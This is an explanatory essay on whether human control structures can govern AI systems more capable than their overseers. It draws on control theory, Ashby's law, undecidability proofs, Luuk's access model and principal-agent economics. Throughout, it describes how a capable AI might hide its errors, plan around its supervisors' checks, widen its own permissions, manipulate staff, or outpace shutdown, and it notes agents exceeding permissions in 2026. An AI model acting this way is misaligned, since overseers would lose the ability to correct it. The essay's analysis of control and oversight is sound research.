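# Whether control structures designed for humans can govern systems more capable than their designers

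## What it means to control a more capable system

In hierarchical control, each level sets limits for the level below and receives reports from it. Companies, armies, governments and industrial plants all work this way. The controller is the party that sets the goals, watches the results and corrects them. The controlled system is the person, body or machine whose behaviour the controller tries to steer. People built most of these structures to govern other people, or machines whose workings somebody on site understood. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a different case, in which the controlled system is better than its controller at the work the controller hands over.

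Managers sometimes have to approve work they cannot evaluate themselves. A bank manager, for example, may have to approve a change to the software that moves customers' money without being able to read the code. She has a summary by the engineer who wrote it, some test results he chose, and her memory of how his earlier changes turned out. She can refuse to sign, ask a second engineer, and dismiss the first if payments fail next week, so her approval is worth something even though she cannot judge the code herself. But suppose no second engineer understands the code either, a new change arrives every few minutes, and the bank cannot open in the morning without it. She still has the same title and signs the same form, but it is unclear whether she controls anything. The same question arises when an AI system takes the engineer's place and, in the widest version, humanity takes hers.

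### The control loop

The manager works in a loop, setting a goal, observing what happens, comparing the result with the goal and correcting the difference. In a hierarchy, the manager also reports to the level above, which uses the report when it runs the same loop for its own, larger goal.

| Step | Firm | Ministry | Industrial plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a goal | A division head gives each team a budget | A minister sets a maximum waiting time for hospitals | An engineer sets a reactor temperature |
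| Observe | Teams file monthly accounts | Hospitals send in their figures | A sensor measures the temperature |
| Compare | Finance staff check spending against budget | Officials check the figures against the target | A control unit computes the difference |
| Correct | The division head cuts orders or moves staff | The ministry moves money or changes a hospital's management | A valve opens and coolant flows |
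| Report upwards | The board receives one figure for the division | The minister receives a briefing | The shift supervisor receives the log and may change the set temperature |

The last row matters most for what follows. A board sees one figure where the division head saw forty invoices. The board needs such summaries to do its work, but as a result, people at the top of a hierarchy see the world mostly through reports written by those below them.

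A controller that sets high-level goals discovers its own mistakes late. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) sorts goals into levels from management theory. Operational goals, at the bottom, are procedural and fairly easy to check. Tactical goals support the strategic goals at the top, which are long-term, loosely specified and hard to prove wrong at the outset. A plant operator may learn within minutes that a valve has stuck, but a minister may need years to find out that a policy has failed.

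The fields that use this loop define control differently. Among the definitions that Chin and colleagues collect, a military one describes control as the authority a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate organisations, and an engineering one describes it as manipulating an input to make an output behave in a desired way. A commander whose troops ignore him can therefore have control under the military definition but not under the engineering one.

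### A definition and four conditions

Chin and colleagues propose defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, a definition meant to fit both a thermostat and a government. A goal counts only if it is not a foregone conclusion, so nobody controls the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does. An honest lottery is also outside anyone's control, because a ticket holder can win but not reliably.

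They give four conditions for being in control and illustrate them with a running example, a delivery company. The company must be able to set goals and reset them, for instance when bad weather closes a road and the planned delivery no longer makes sense. It needs a working control loop, which they reduce to sensing, decision-making and intervention. It needs requisite variety, a wide enough range of responses to cope with whatever the environment produces. Finally, its drivers' goals must be sufficiently aligned with its own where the two meet. A driver's wish to learn the guitar in the evenings doesn't interfere with deliveries, but a driver who marks parcels as delivered so that he can go home early is misaligned, because he is pursuing something other than what his principal, the party that delegated the task, wants.

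Control in this sense always concerns a particular goal. Chin and colleagues define it using a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which takes a goal *g* and a system *s* for pursuing it and returns "yes" when the goal is plausible and the system can reliably reach it. A controller is in control of a given *g* if some available *s* returns "yes". It can therefore control one goal but not another, even when the second is a sub-goal of the first. The delivery company gets its parcels delivered without deciding how its driver takes each corner, and a shepherd with a dog moves the flock without directing each sheep. Not knowing the details therefore does not prove that a controller has lost control, and the bank manager's inability to read code does not settle whether she has.

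Some social theorists think even this is too generous. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec, who hold that nobody can command a social system from outside, only disturb it and see how it responds. Chin and colleagues answer that someone who understands how a system responds, and can intervene so that it reliably ends up where they want, has imperfect but meaningful control. Once this is granted, I find no practical difference between the two positions, though the theorists would emphasize how little an outsider can do.

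The definition has two gaps that matter for systems more capable than their controllers. First, Chin and colleagues let whoever sets the goal decide what counts as "plausible" and "reliable". A machine that runs 95% of the time may be reliable enough for an office but useless where one failure is irreversible. Second, the definition depends mainly on whether goals come about, and much less on whether the controller can tell. The bank manager is in control if her engineer is honest and competent but not if he hides his mistakes, even though the papers on her desk may be identical in both cases.

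### What the hierarchy takes for granted

Hierarchies rest on the assumption that those above know enough to judge the work of those below or, failing that, can replace them, punish them or do without them. Only judging the work requires understanding it, which is why people who know little can often govern people who know a lot. But the other remedies still require the controller to notice a bad result in time to act. Replacement also requires another candidate who does not share the first one's faults. Punishment works only on a party that has something to lose and cannot dodge the penalty, and a controller cannot do without a system on which everything else has come to depend.

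How far a more capable system weakens these remedies depends on what "more capable" means. The capability gap, the distance by which the controlled system exceeds its controller on the tasks that matter, has at least five parts:

- **Speed.** The system acts before the controller can compare and correct.
- **Knowledge.** The system has facts that the controller lacks, so the controller must rely on its reports.
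- **Reasoning.** The controller has all the facts and still cannot follow the argument from them to the conclusion.
- **Strategic skill.** The system can predict what the controller will check and plan around it.
- **Power.** The system has the money, access or force to resist correction.

A controller may have an advantage over what it controls in one respect and a disadvantage in another. A minister, for example, usually knows less than her officials but can still move them to other posts. The mathematician Norbert Wiener reported an early example among machines in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, checkers programs could beat the people who had programmed them, but they were still clumsy at finishing off a won game.

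A controller is probably in the worst position when the system it supervises is better at strategy, because this makes the evidence that every other remedy relies on unreliable. Wiener's account of games suggests how this could happen. He wrote that Nelson studied the record of the fleets he faced and acted boldly where he knew them to be inexperienced, rather than planning against a perfect enemy. A system with a long record of its supervisor's habits could treat the supervisor the same way. This extends Wiener's point, which was about how players and machines choose a policy.

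Power also needs to be distinguished from intelligence. The economist Joshua Gans, quoted at length in *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), treats controlling a superintelligence as a version of the problem any principal has with an agent whose goals differ. In his account, a control problem arises when the AI and the person who starts it have different interests, the AI would do best with more resources than are held by parties no more powerful than that person, and the AI has more power than that person. Intelligence is not one of these conditions, so a highly intelligent system with no means of acting on its own poses no control problem, at least until it finds a way to use its intelligence to gain power.

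### Turing, Wiener and Good

People have worried about controlling more capable machines since the early days of computing, though early writers focused on different aspects of the capability gap. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a 1951 talk on BBC Radio, Turing warned that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do. He allowed that people might keep such machines subservient, for instance "by turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*), but expected that humans would still feel humbled as a species. He was less reassuring in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), where he argued that machines would not die, could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, and would at some stage take control.

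Turing's switch is the last of the hierarchy's remedies, which is doing without the machine. Wiener explained why it might fail even when the machine is no cleverer than its operator. He argued that machines can outdo people at a task through speed and precision alone, and that people may not understand what a machine did until long after it has finished, when criticism is too late to be useful. For the same reason, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he receives no signals about where his limbs are. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner can stop production at any time, but he goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

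Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. In the terms of Chin and colleagues, people must rely entirely on goal alignment when the control loop is broken.

Wiener also doubted that alignment would come without a sacrifice. A slaveholder wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but Wiener held that complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. He supposed that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a duller Roman master. He offered no historical evidence for this, and his argument is stronger when both qualities are complete than when they are partial. Chin and colleagues describe a milder version, in which rules that force a subordinate to comply usually limit what it can do, so the controller gives up some usefulness for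 some obedience. A delivery company, for example, gives its drivers only some discretion. The trade-off does not show where the balance lies for a system far more capable than its controller.

The British mathematician I. J. Good was more hopeful. He opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, which could in turn design even better ones. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo noted that people who quote Good usually omit both his opening sentence and this proviso.

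Under this proviso, the controller learns how to control the system from the system itself. The bank manager who cannot judge her engineer's code would be asking the engineer himself how best to supervise him. His advice may be excellent, but she needs some other reason to trust it. Good had looked for such reasons in earlier work. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) thought the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962) wanted there eventually to be a single machine "oracle", controlled by the United Nations, so that rival machines would not come into conflict. The first proposal relies on the machine's motives and the second on a human institution, but neither explains how people would check that the arrangement was working.

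### Where AI systems stood in late 2026

AI systems are ahead of people in some respects but, by most accounts, not in all. In September 2026, CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* described AI agents as programs that could already carry out tasks on their own and work together, and credited AI with advances in weather forecasting and drug design. Superintelligence, AI that significantly outperforms all people on essentially all cognitive tasks, did not yet exist. Max Tegmark of MIT thought people were close to being outsmarted. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that current systems were nowhere near people's general capabilities, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution cited multitasking as a skill at which people were still better. These are expert opinions rather than measurements, and West's example is hard to reconcile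 with agents that divide work among themselves.

Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose some control because of AI far below superintelligence, even if no AI gains that control. Their examples include courts that receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can examine and journals that receive more fake submissions than they can review.

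## What control theory and computability theory prove

Arguments that people cannot control a system smarter than themselves draw on three mathematical results. One is a theorem from the 1950s, the source of requisite variety, which is one of the four conditions for control that Chin and colleagues list. The others are a 1970 theorem about models and an older result about problems that no computer program can solve. Each result limits what a controller can do, but none proves that people cannot control a smarter system. If one did, there would be little point in studying institutions or running experiments.

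### Ashby's table game

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby derived the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) from a two-player game. D, for disturbance, picks a row of a table. R, for regulator, sees D's choice and then picks a column. The letter in the cell where the row and column meet is the outcome. In Ashby's first table, each player has three moves and every row contains the letters a, b and c in a different order. Whichever row D picks, R can get any of the three letters by choosing the right column, so R has complete control of the outcome.

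Most tables are less generous. The law applies to tables in which no outcome appears twice in the same column. In other words, if R's response stays fixed, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Without this condition R might be able to pick one column, stay there and let the table do the work. Ashby's main example has nine disturbances and three responses:

| Disturbance | First response | Second response | Third response |
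|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k | f | f |
| 2 | f | k | e |
| 3 | a | m | k |
| 4 | b | b | b |
| 5 | c | c | q |
| 6 | m | h | h |
| 7 | d | j | d |
| 8 | j | a | p |
| 9 | h | l | n |

Suppose R tries to get a k every time. Since k occurs just once per column, R needs a different column for each of the first three rows. By the fourth row R has run out of columns, so a second outcome has to appear. The same limit applies to any letter, so each outcome can cover at most three rows, and nine rows need at least 9/3 = 3 outcomes. In general, with *r* disturbances and *c* responses, at least *r*/*c* outcomes remain.

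R may not be able to reach this minimum. In the table above, rows 4 and 5 share no letters with any other row, so five outcomes remain even if R plays perfectly.

Ashby also proved the law in the language of information theory, for players who keep moving indefinitely. The entropy H(X) measures in bits how uncertain X is, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Write E for the outcome. The condition on columns now becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), meaning that once the response is known, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The proof takes one line:

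H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E)

The two sides of the equals sign are both the joint uncertainty of D and R. The next step uses the condition, and the last holds because knowing R can never make E more uncertain on average. Rearranging gives H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R) + H(R|D). Since entropies like these cannot be negative, it follows that

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R)

The term H(R|D) is zero when the disturbance fully determines the response. A regulator that responds partly at random wastes some of its variety. In the nine-by-three game, nine equally likely disturbances carry log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits of entropy, and three responses carry at most 1.58. The outcome therefore has at least 1.58 bits, as much as three equally likely outcomes.

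One of Ashby's exercises applies this to a hierarchy. A general faces an army of ten divisions. He receives reports through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute at two bits a letter for eight hours a day, so he can receive at most 576,000 bits a day. He can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours a day, which comes to 360,000 bits. Even with perfect intelligence about the enemy and a better strategy, he can remove no more than 360,000 bits of uncertainty a day through his own orders.

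### Applying the law to a smarter system

The pessimistic argument treats an AI system as D and people as R. The AI has more possible moves than people have responses, so people cannot control some outcomes. Ashby stressed that the law does not depend on experiment and that no invention can overturn it, because it is a fact about rectangular tables. The argument therefore depends on whether such a table correctly describes people trying to control an AI system.

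Intelligence and variety are different things. A chess champion has the same legal moves as a beginner, and a machine that prints random digits has enormous variety but no intelligence. Control depends on how many different results the system could bring about on the matters the controller cares about, compared with how many useful responses the controller has. A smarter system will probably find more such results, but its permissions and physical surroundings also determine how many it can bring about.

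Controllers also seldom need one exact outcome. Ashby's thermostatic water bath, for example, only has to stay between 36 and 37°C. In the nine-by-three game, three responses may be enough if three of the outcomes are acceptable, but the controller needs nine responses if only one outcome is acceptable.

The condition that no outcome repeats within a column sometimes fails, which helps the controller. Ashby showed that if each outcome can occur up to *k* times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes drops to *r*/(*kc*). A tortoise's shell, for example, reduces many kinds of blows and bites to much the same slight disturbance while the tortoise does nothing. An off-switch is an extreme case, because cutting the power stops a machine whatever it was about to do, so one response can handle any amount of variety. But the controller loses all the machine's work, and the switch helps only if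 it still functions and somebody presses it in time, which the owner of Wiener's bottle factory failed to do.

The law is also less restrictive than it looks because a regulator can build or choose another regulator. Ashby imagined twenty men who have to keep two thousand rooms at constant temperature and humidity. They cannot adjust the controls in every room themselves, but they may succeed if they become mechanics and look after air-conditioners. In his simpler example, a water bath that needs correcting 100 times a day requires 36,500 choices a year between "warmer" and "cooler", at one bit each. If making a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, the designer gets about 36 times as much regulation over the year as he put in. At the end of the book, Ashby wondered whether people could build a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with the ills of society.

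The extra regulation has to come from somewhere. In the air-conditioning example, it comes from the engineers who designed the machines and from the air in each room, which the machines measure directly. In human hierarchies, it comes from subordinates. Ashby wrote elsewhere in the book that Hitler's power to regulate Germany, commonly described as total, amounted to "just 1 man-power". A dictator with officials gets much more regulation than that, but most of it comes from the officials' knowledge and choices.

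Ashby noted that his mechanics succeed only if they can keep the air-conditioners in order. He also showed that a perfect regulator gives complete control to whoever sets its target, assuming the regulator must obey. An air-conditioner has no aims of its own, and a mechanic can test one in an afternoon. An AI system that regulates other AI systems on people's behalf might be much harder to test, and its behaviour would then be a new disturbance for people to deal with. Gans, an economist whom Yampolskiy quotes, pointed out that an AI that switches on a more powerful AI has a control problem too. Amplification still helps a great deal, but only to the extent that people can choose and maintain the first intermediate regulator well.

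Delay causes a separate difficulty. Ashby's water bath reacts to a cold flask only after its water has begun to cool. Because such a regulator gets its information from its own errors, it can't eliminate them completely. Many organisations supervise their staff in the same way, by waiting for complaints or losses. This works when errors are small and reversible, but it gives no protection against a first error that nobody can undo.

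### Does a good regulator need a model?

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) proved, under conditions they called very broad, that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning roughly that its parts and relations match those of the system. They concluded that a living brain must form models of its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently. The theorem appears to support another pessimistic argument, that people cannot regulate a mind far better than theirs because they cannot form an accurate model of it.

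Critics have found that the theorem proves much less than its title states. John Wentworth's blog post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) calls the claim "simply false" if making a model has its usual meaning of working out a system's variables and structure from some information about them. On Wentworth's reading, the proof shows only that every optimal regulator without unnecessary noise is equivalent to one that first reconstructs the values of the system's variables and then picks its output from those values. Equivalent regulators give the same output in every situation, even if only one of them reconstructs anything. Wentworth also finds faults in the proof of this weaker claim, and offers a modified theorem with a condition under which an optimal, minimal regulator must build a model internally.

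*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) adds that the original 1970 theorem covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". Its own version covers every good regulator, but shows only that each has a model in a weaker sense. This model may be trivial, and it is part of a stance that an observer can choose to take towards the regulator, so it need not be a component that someone could find inside. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) finds no immediate use for the 1970 theorem in work on neural networks, partly because the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

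The bank manager from the earlier example shows why a trivial model can be enough. She could require two signatures for every transfer above a certain sum, which would limit the bank's losses whatever her engineer is thinking. She can apply this rule without a model of his mind, as long as she can tell large transfers from small ones.

Even if the criticism is right, a controller can respond differently to two situations only if it observes some difference between them. A manager can't respond to an engineer's mistakes, for example, if he hides every sign of them from her. A more capable system doesn't automatically hide its mistakes, but it may be better at keeping them hidden.

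### Why no universal test for harm exists

A controller might inspect a system's program first and switch it on only if it is safe, instead of correcting the system as it runs. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue that no general method of inspection can work. They rely on the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no procedure can determine in finite time, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop.

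The new proof converts a test for harm into a test for halting:

1. Suppose that a test exists which takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running the program on that input would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I* for which someone wants to know whether *T* halts.
3. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where it can do no harm, and then, if *T* ever finishes, runs a routine that harms people.
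4. This new program harms people if *T* halts on *I*, and otherwise it does not.
5. The test for harm would therefore reveal whether *T* halts, for every *T* and every *I*. Turing and Church proved that nothing can do this, so the test cannot exist.

Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable. Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program and has at least one operation that harms people. They also use Rice's theorem of 1953, under which no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. They infer from this that people might not even be able to tell when a superintelligence had arrived.

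The proof is correct, but it rules out only a test that covers every possible program, always reaches an answer and never makes a mistake. The theorem does not apply to a checker that does not always have to reach an answer. Such a checker could approve only programs it can prove harmless and reject all the rest, including many harmless ones. The bank could adopt this rule now and accept only software changes that its engineer has written in a form the checker can handle. The protection would then depend on how well the bank had defined harm.

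*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, makes this objection with an analogy. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but mathematicians have proved Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers likewise study particular programs, which they can write to be easier to check, and researchers have formally verified that an operating system was correctly implemented. CSER agrees that a system that ran arbitrary programs as subroutines would be unpredictable in principle, but sees no reason to build one, because the problems people want solved are not arbitrary.

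Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They note that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. A machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change would take the state of the world as its input, so they think it could not work under such restrictions. This is a judgement about what useful systems need, and it doesn't follow from the theorem. It is also the more worrying part of their case, because developers train today's AI systems on data instead of writing them line by line in a form that can be formally verified. CSER concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

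The undecidability proof doesn't apply to a program that has to stop after a fixed number of steps, because such a program always halts. In principle, someone could run it in a simulation and look at the result. But the simulation would have to include how people and markets react, and someone would have to define harm precisely enough for a computer to recognise it. These practical obstacles may be insurmountable for a capable system, but they don't come from computability theory.

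Some cases of an undecidable problem can also be solved. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss busy beavers, simple machines that start with a blank tape, leave as many marks on it as any machine of their size can, and then stop. No general procedure can recognise them. When they wrote, the record for machines with five internal states was 4,098 marks after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other machines remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. However, the effort needed grows without limit as machines get larger, and AI systems are far larger than five-state machines.

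*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) examines when it is logically possible to prove something about an arbitrary machine's behaviour. In practice, people may have to settle for less than proof. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods exist, but at best these could make the error rate as small as one likes, never zero. Human hierarchies have never eliminated error either. Yampolskiy replies that partial safety is no safety when the survival of humanity is at stake, and that nobody has proved the control problem to be solvable. The lack of such a proof leaves the question open. He quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's distinction between two meanings of "impossible", a mathematical proof from stated axioms and "I can't see any way to do that". A universal test for harm is impossible in the first sense, but the claim that nobody can control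 a superintelligence is, so far, only of the second kind.

### Intelligence and power

A controller who cannot predict what a program will do may still be able to limit what it can do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the effects of AI depend more on power, the ability to change one's environment, than on intelligence. They expect people to control capable systems with fairly ordinary measures, such as monitoring, audits and tight limits on access.

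Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turns a similar position into a model. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, describes an agent's real-world impact with the expression

IKC + KC + C

*I* is intelligence, which Luuk defines as skill at picking hypotheses that turn out to be right, given the same knowledge and computing budget. *K* is usable knowledge. *C* is the set of actions the agent can take with its permissions, tools and physical access. (Luuk calls *C* "control", meaning the agent's control over the world, not anybody's control over the agent.) Each variable ranges from 0 to 1. The three terms stand for discovery through intelligence, the use of existing know-how, and the use of access alone.

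Because access (*C*) appears in every term, an agent without any access has no impact, however intelligent it is. For an agent with knowledge *K* = 0.5 and access *C* = 0.1, raising intelligence from 0 to 1 lifts the total from 0.15 to 0.2, whereas an agent with the same knowledge, no intelligence and full access scores 1.5. Luuk illustrates this with a ruler of ordinary ability who inherits an autocratic state and does enormous harm with it. He presents the expression as an accounting device, not a calibrated law. The expression assumes that access dominates, so it cannot be used as evidence for that claim.

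Luuk then asks what a rapid catastrophe, meaning one within minutes to a couple of weeks, would require. A superintelligent agent would have to exist, have the necessary knowledge or obtain it quickly, quickly use that knowledge to gain access to something dangerous, and misuse the access at once. He thinks the usual stories tend to fail either at obtaining knowledge, because physical experiments take time, or at gaining access, because institutions can insist on approvals.

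He tests this with a simulation in which an agent searches for useful discoveries. It chooses among 100 real hypotheses, some of which it can test only after confirming others, and in most scenarios also among decoys that never pay off. Intelligence is the probability β that the agent picks the best hypothesis available instead of a random one. If a share *r* of the hypotheses on offer is productive, the agent picks a productive one with probability β + (1 − β)*r*. Comparing a "superintelligent" agent (β = 0.9) with a "regular" one (β = 0.1) gives a speed advantage of

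(0.9 + 0.1*r*) / (0.1 + 0.9*r*)

The advantage is only about 1.7 when half the hypotheses are productive. It rises toward an upper limit of 0.9/0.1 = 9 as productive hypotheses become rarer. Each test takes the same time for both agents, since a more capable chemist can't avoid waiting for the reaction.

Luuk ran agents at five levels of intelligence through six scenarios, 100 times each. In two scenarios, he added authorisation delays to tests of the ten hypotheses that the most other hypotheses depended on. Those tests took 20 times as long in the digital scenario and 5 times as long in the physical one. The table shows the average time each agent took to make all the discoveries available to it.

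| Scenario | Knowledge at start | Decoys per real hypothesis | Time per test | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 70% | 0 | 1 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 70% | 3 | 1 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital, no delays | 10% | 9 | 1 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with delays | 10% | 9 | 1 | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
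| Physical, no delays | 10% | 9 | 100 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with delays | 10% | 9 | 100 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Luuk concludes that authorisation delays burden superintelligent agents disproportionately. In the digital case, delays made the superintelligent agent 4.9 times slower and the regular agent only 1.6 times slower. The regular agent already spends most of its time on useless tests, so waiting adds proportionately less. The superintelligent agent puts off the resource-intensive steps, finishes everything else quickly, and then has to wait.

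His figures support that in relative terms, but they are less reassuring than he suggests. The regular agent lost more time in absolute terms, 56 units against the superintelligent agent's 41. The superintelligent agent with delays also finished well before the regular agent without them, in both the digital and the physical case. Every delay in the simulation ended in permission, so delays only postponed the agent's actions. A real institution would have to use that time to examine the request and sometimes refuse it.

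The results also fit poorly with the paper's title. Reducing intelligence from 0.9 to 0.1 lengthened the digital search from 10.5 to 90.3 units, while adding delays lengthened it only to 51.5, and the physical scenarios show the same pattern. Luuk acknowledges that lower intelligence slows progress substantially in every scenario. He argues on practical grounds that if a system improves itself rapidly, no operator can reduce its intelligence fast enough, and if it improves slowly, limits on access and knowledge also have time to work. He adds that developers have little incentive to hold systems back, because less intelligent systems are less useful.

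### Digital domains and self-granted permissions

Luuk offers the simulation as an illustration of his assumptions, not as an empirical model of deployed AI. He acknowledges that it leaves out competition between developers and knowledge gained by reasoning alone. It also keeps the time per test fixed, although better instruments could shorten later experiments. He calls the fixed test time the model's strongest structural commitment.

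Luuk's most important concession concerns purely digital work, where an agent can run tests at the speed of computation, so the physical bottleneck disappears and only barriers to access remain. He accepts that these barriers are not enough if an agent gets past them before anyone reacts and then acts immediately, for example by moving money at machine speed or reconfiguring a cloud service with a stolen credential. He therefore recommends putting "physics in the loop" by requiring physical keys or approval from several people before any critical action.

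The obvious reply to the whole position is that a capable system may be able to widen its own permissions. Luuk's bookkeeping hides this possibility to some extent. When an agent hacks its way to new access, he records an increase in *C*, even if only its intelligence made the hack possible. Suppose instead that *C* depends on *I*, with *K* fixed. A small increase in intelligence then changes the agent's impact at the rate

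KC + (IK + K + 1) × dC/dI

where dC/dI is the rate at which extra intelligence turns into extra access. If that rate is zero, only the term KC is left, and intelligence matters little to an agent with little access. But the other term grows quickly. With *I* and *K* at 0.5 and *C* at 0.1, it overtakes KC once *C* rises by about 0.03 per unit of intelligence. The disagreement between Luuk and his critics is largely about the size of dC/dI.

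Luuk discusses an extreme version of the reply, on which every sufficiently complex system contains a flaw that leads to critical authority, and a superintelligence will find it. He grants that if this is true, restricting access is ultimately futile and only alignment remains. But he denies that it follows from superintelligence. The agent would have to find such a flaw, have the information and access needed to exploit it, and act before the defenders responded, and whether it could depends on how people built the particular system. He answers the worry about manipulation similarly. An agent may talk one employee into almost anything, but that is not enough if a critical action needs a second person to confirm it through a separate channel.

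dC/dI therefore has to be measured separately for each architecture. It is evidently above zero in some, since AI agents exceeded their permissions in several incidents in 2026. Luuk's defence also assumes the barriers stay where the designers put them. He notes that commercial pressure favours agents with broad permissions, and that firms have an incentive to weaken approval steps that slow their agents down. A system could therefore gain access without breaking in, because the people responsible for a barrier had removed it to save time.

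## What theories of delegation say when the agent knows more

A principal may also give an agent more access on purpose, because the agent knows more about the work. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s in principal-agent theory, which models what a principal should do when the agent carrying out a task has better information and somewhat different aims. Most of the models concern employees, managers and contractors. They matter here because they quantify how much divergence from her own aims a principal should accept in exchange for an agent's knowledge, which the theorems about control leave open.

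### Hidden information and hidden action

A principal can be ignorant in two ways. Hidden information, or adverse selection, means the agent knows something relevant before the principal commits, as when the seller of a used car knows that it is defective. Hidden action, or moral hazard, means the principal cannot see what the agent does afterwards, such as whether an employee works hard. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, point out that neither causes trouble when both parties want the same thing, because the agent can then report the truth.

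The example of a gold miner illustrates hidden action. If he works hard, he has a two-thirds chance of finding $2,000 worth of gold, and otherwise he finds $500 worth. If he shirks, the chance of the larger find drops to one third. His employer sees the gold but not the effort. Under a fixed wage, the miner gains nothing by working hard, so he shirks, and she can expect $1,000 before wages. If she adds a $100 bonus for the larger find, hard work raises his chance of earning it from one third to two thirds. That increase is worth about $33 to him, so he works hard if he would accept less than that for the extra effort. She can then expect about $1,433 after the bonus but before the fixed wage, even though she still can't watch him and may know nothing about mining.

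Incentive pay like this needs an outcome that the principal can measure and an agent who wants the reward. The other standard remedies also have requirements. In screening, the principal uses a test or a choice of contracts to separate good agents from bad ones before she commits, which works only if bad agents find good behaviour hard to imitate. A warranty does the same job from the seller's side, because it costs more to the seller of a defective car. Dismissal needs a replacement agent. Monitoring needs somebody who can recognise bad work, and Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's point that a principal who chose an agent for his specialised knowledge can never hope to check his performance completely.

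### How much bias is worth accepting

The basic model of delegation leaves out pay. Suppose the bank manager from the earlier example has to decide how much to spend on replacing the payment system. She does not know the right amount, θ, which lies between 0 and $1 million. If she spends *x*, her loss is (*x* − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. If she decides alone, she does best by spending the average of the amounts she thinks possible, and her expected loss then equals the variance of her uncertainty, *s*².

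Her engineer knows θ but likes new systems, so he would spend θ + *b*. If she leaves the decision to him, she loses *b*² every time. She should therefore delegate when

*b*² < *s*²

If she considers every amount between 0 and 1 equally likely, *s*² is 1/12 and the threshold for *b* is 1/√12, or about 0.29. So she does better letting an engineer who reliably overspends by $280,000 decide than relying on her own best guess.

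A wider knowledge gap makes it rational to accept more bias. If the possible amounts ranged up to $2 million, her *s* would double, and so would the largest bias she should accept. If the agent's knowledge is also imperfect and his error has variance *t*², the condition becomes *b*² < *s*² − *t*². A better AI system has a smaller *t*, and people have a larger *s* on problems they find harder. Both changes make it reasonable to delegate the decision to a system whose aims fit less well.

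The bias is still harmful, because near the threshold the overspending uses up almost everything the manager gains from her engineer's knowledge. An engineer who could estimate how little she knows could push his demands almost to the threshold, and she would still be right to delegate.

The model also assumes that she knows *b*. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, consider this unrealistic for AI systems, and dropping the assumption can change the decision. A principal who is unsure of the bias has to compare *s*² with the average value of *b*². Suppose the manager is 95% confident that her engineer has no bias but thinks there is a 5% chance that he would overspend by $2 million. His average bias is 0.1, well below the threshold. But the average of *b*² is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, more than twice 1/12, so she should make the decision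 herself even though he is probably unbiased. Because losses are quadratic, a small chance of severe misalignment can be worse than certain mild misalignment.

### Asking for advice instead

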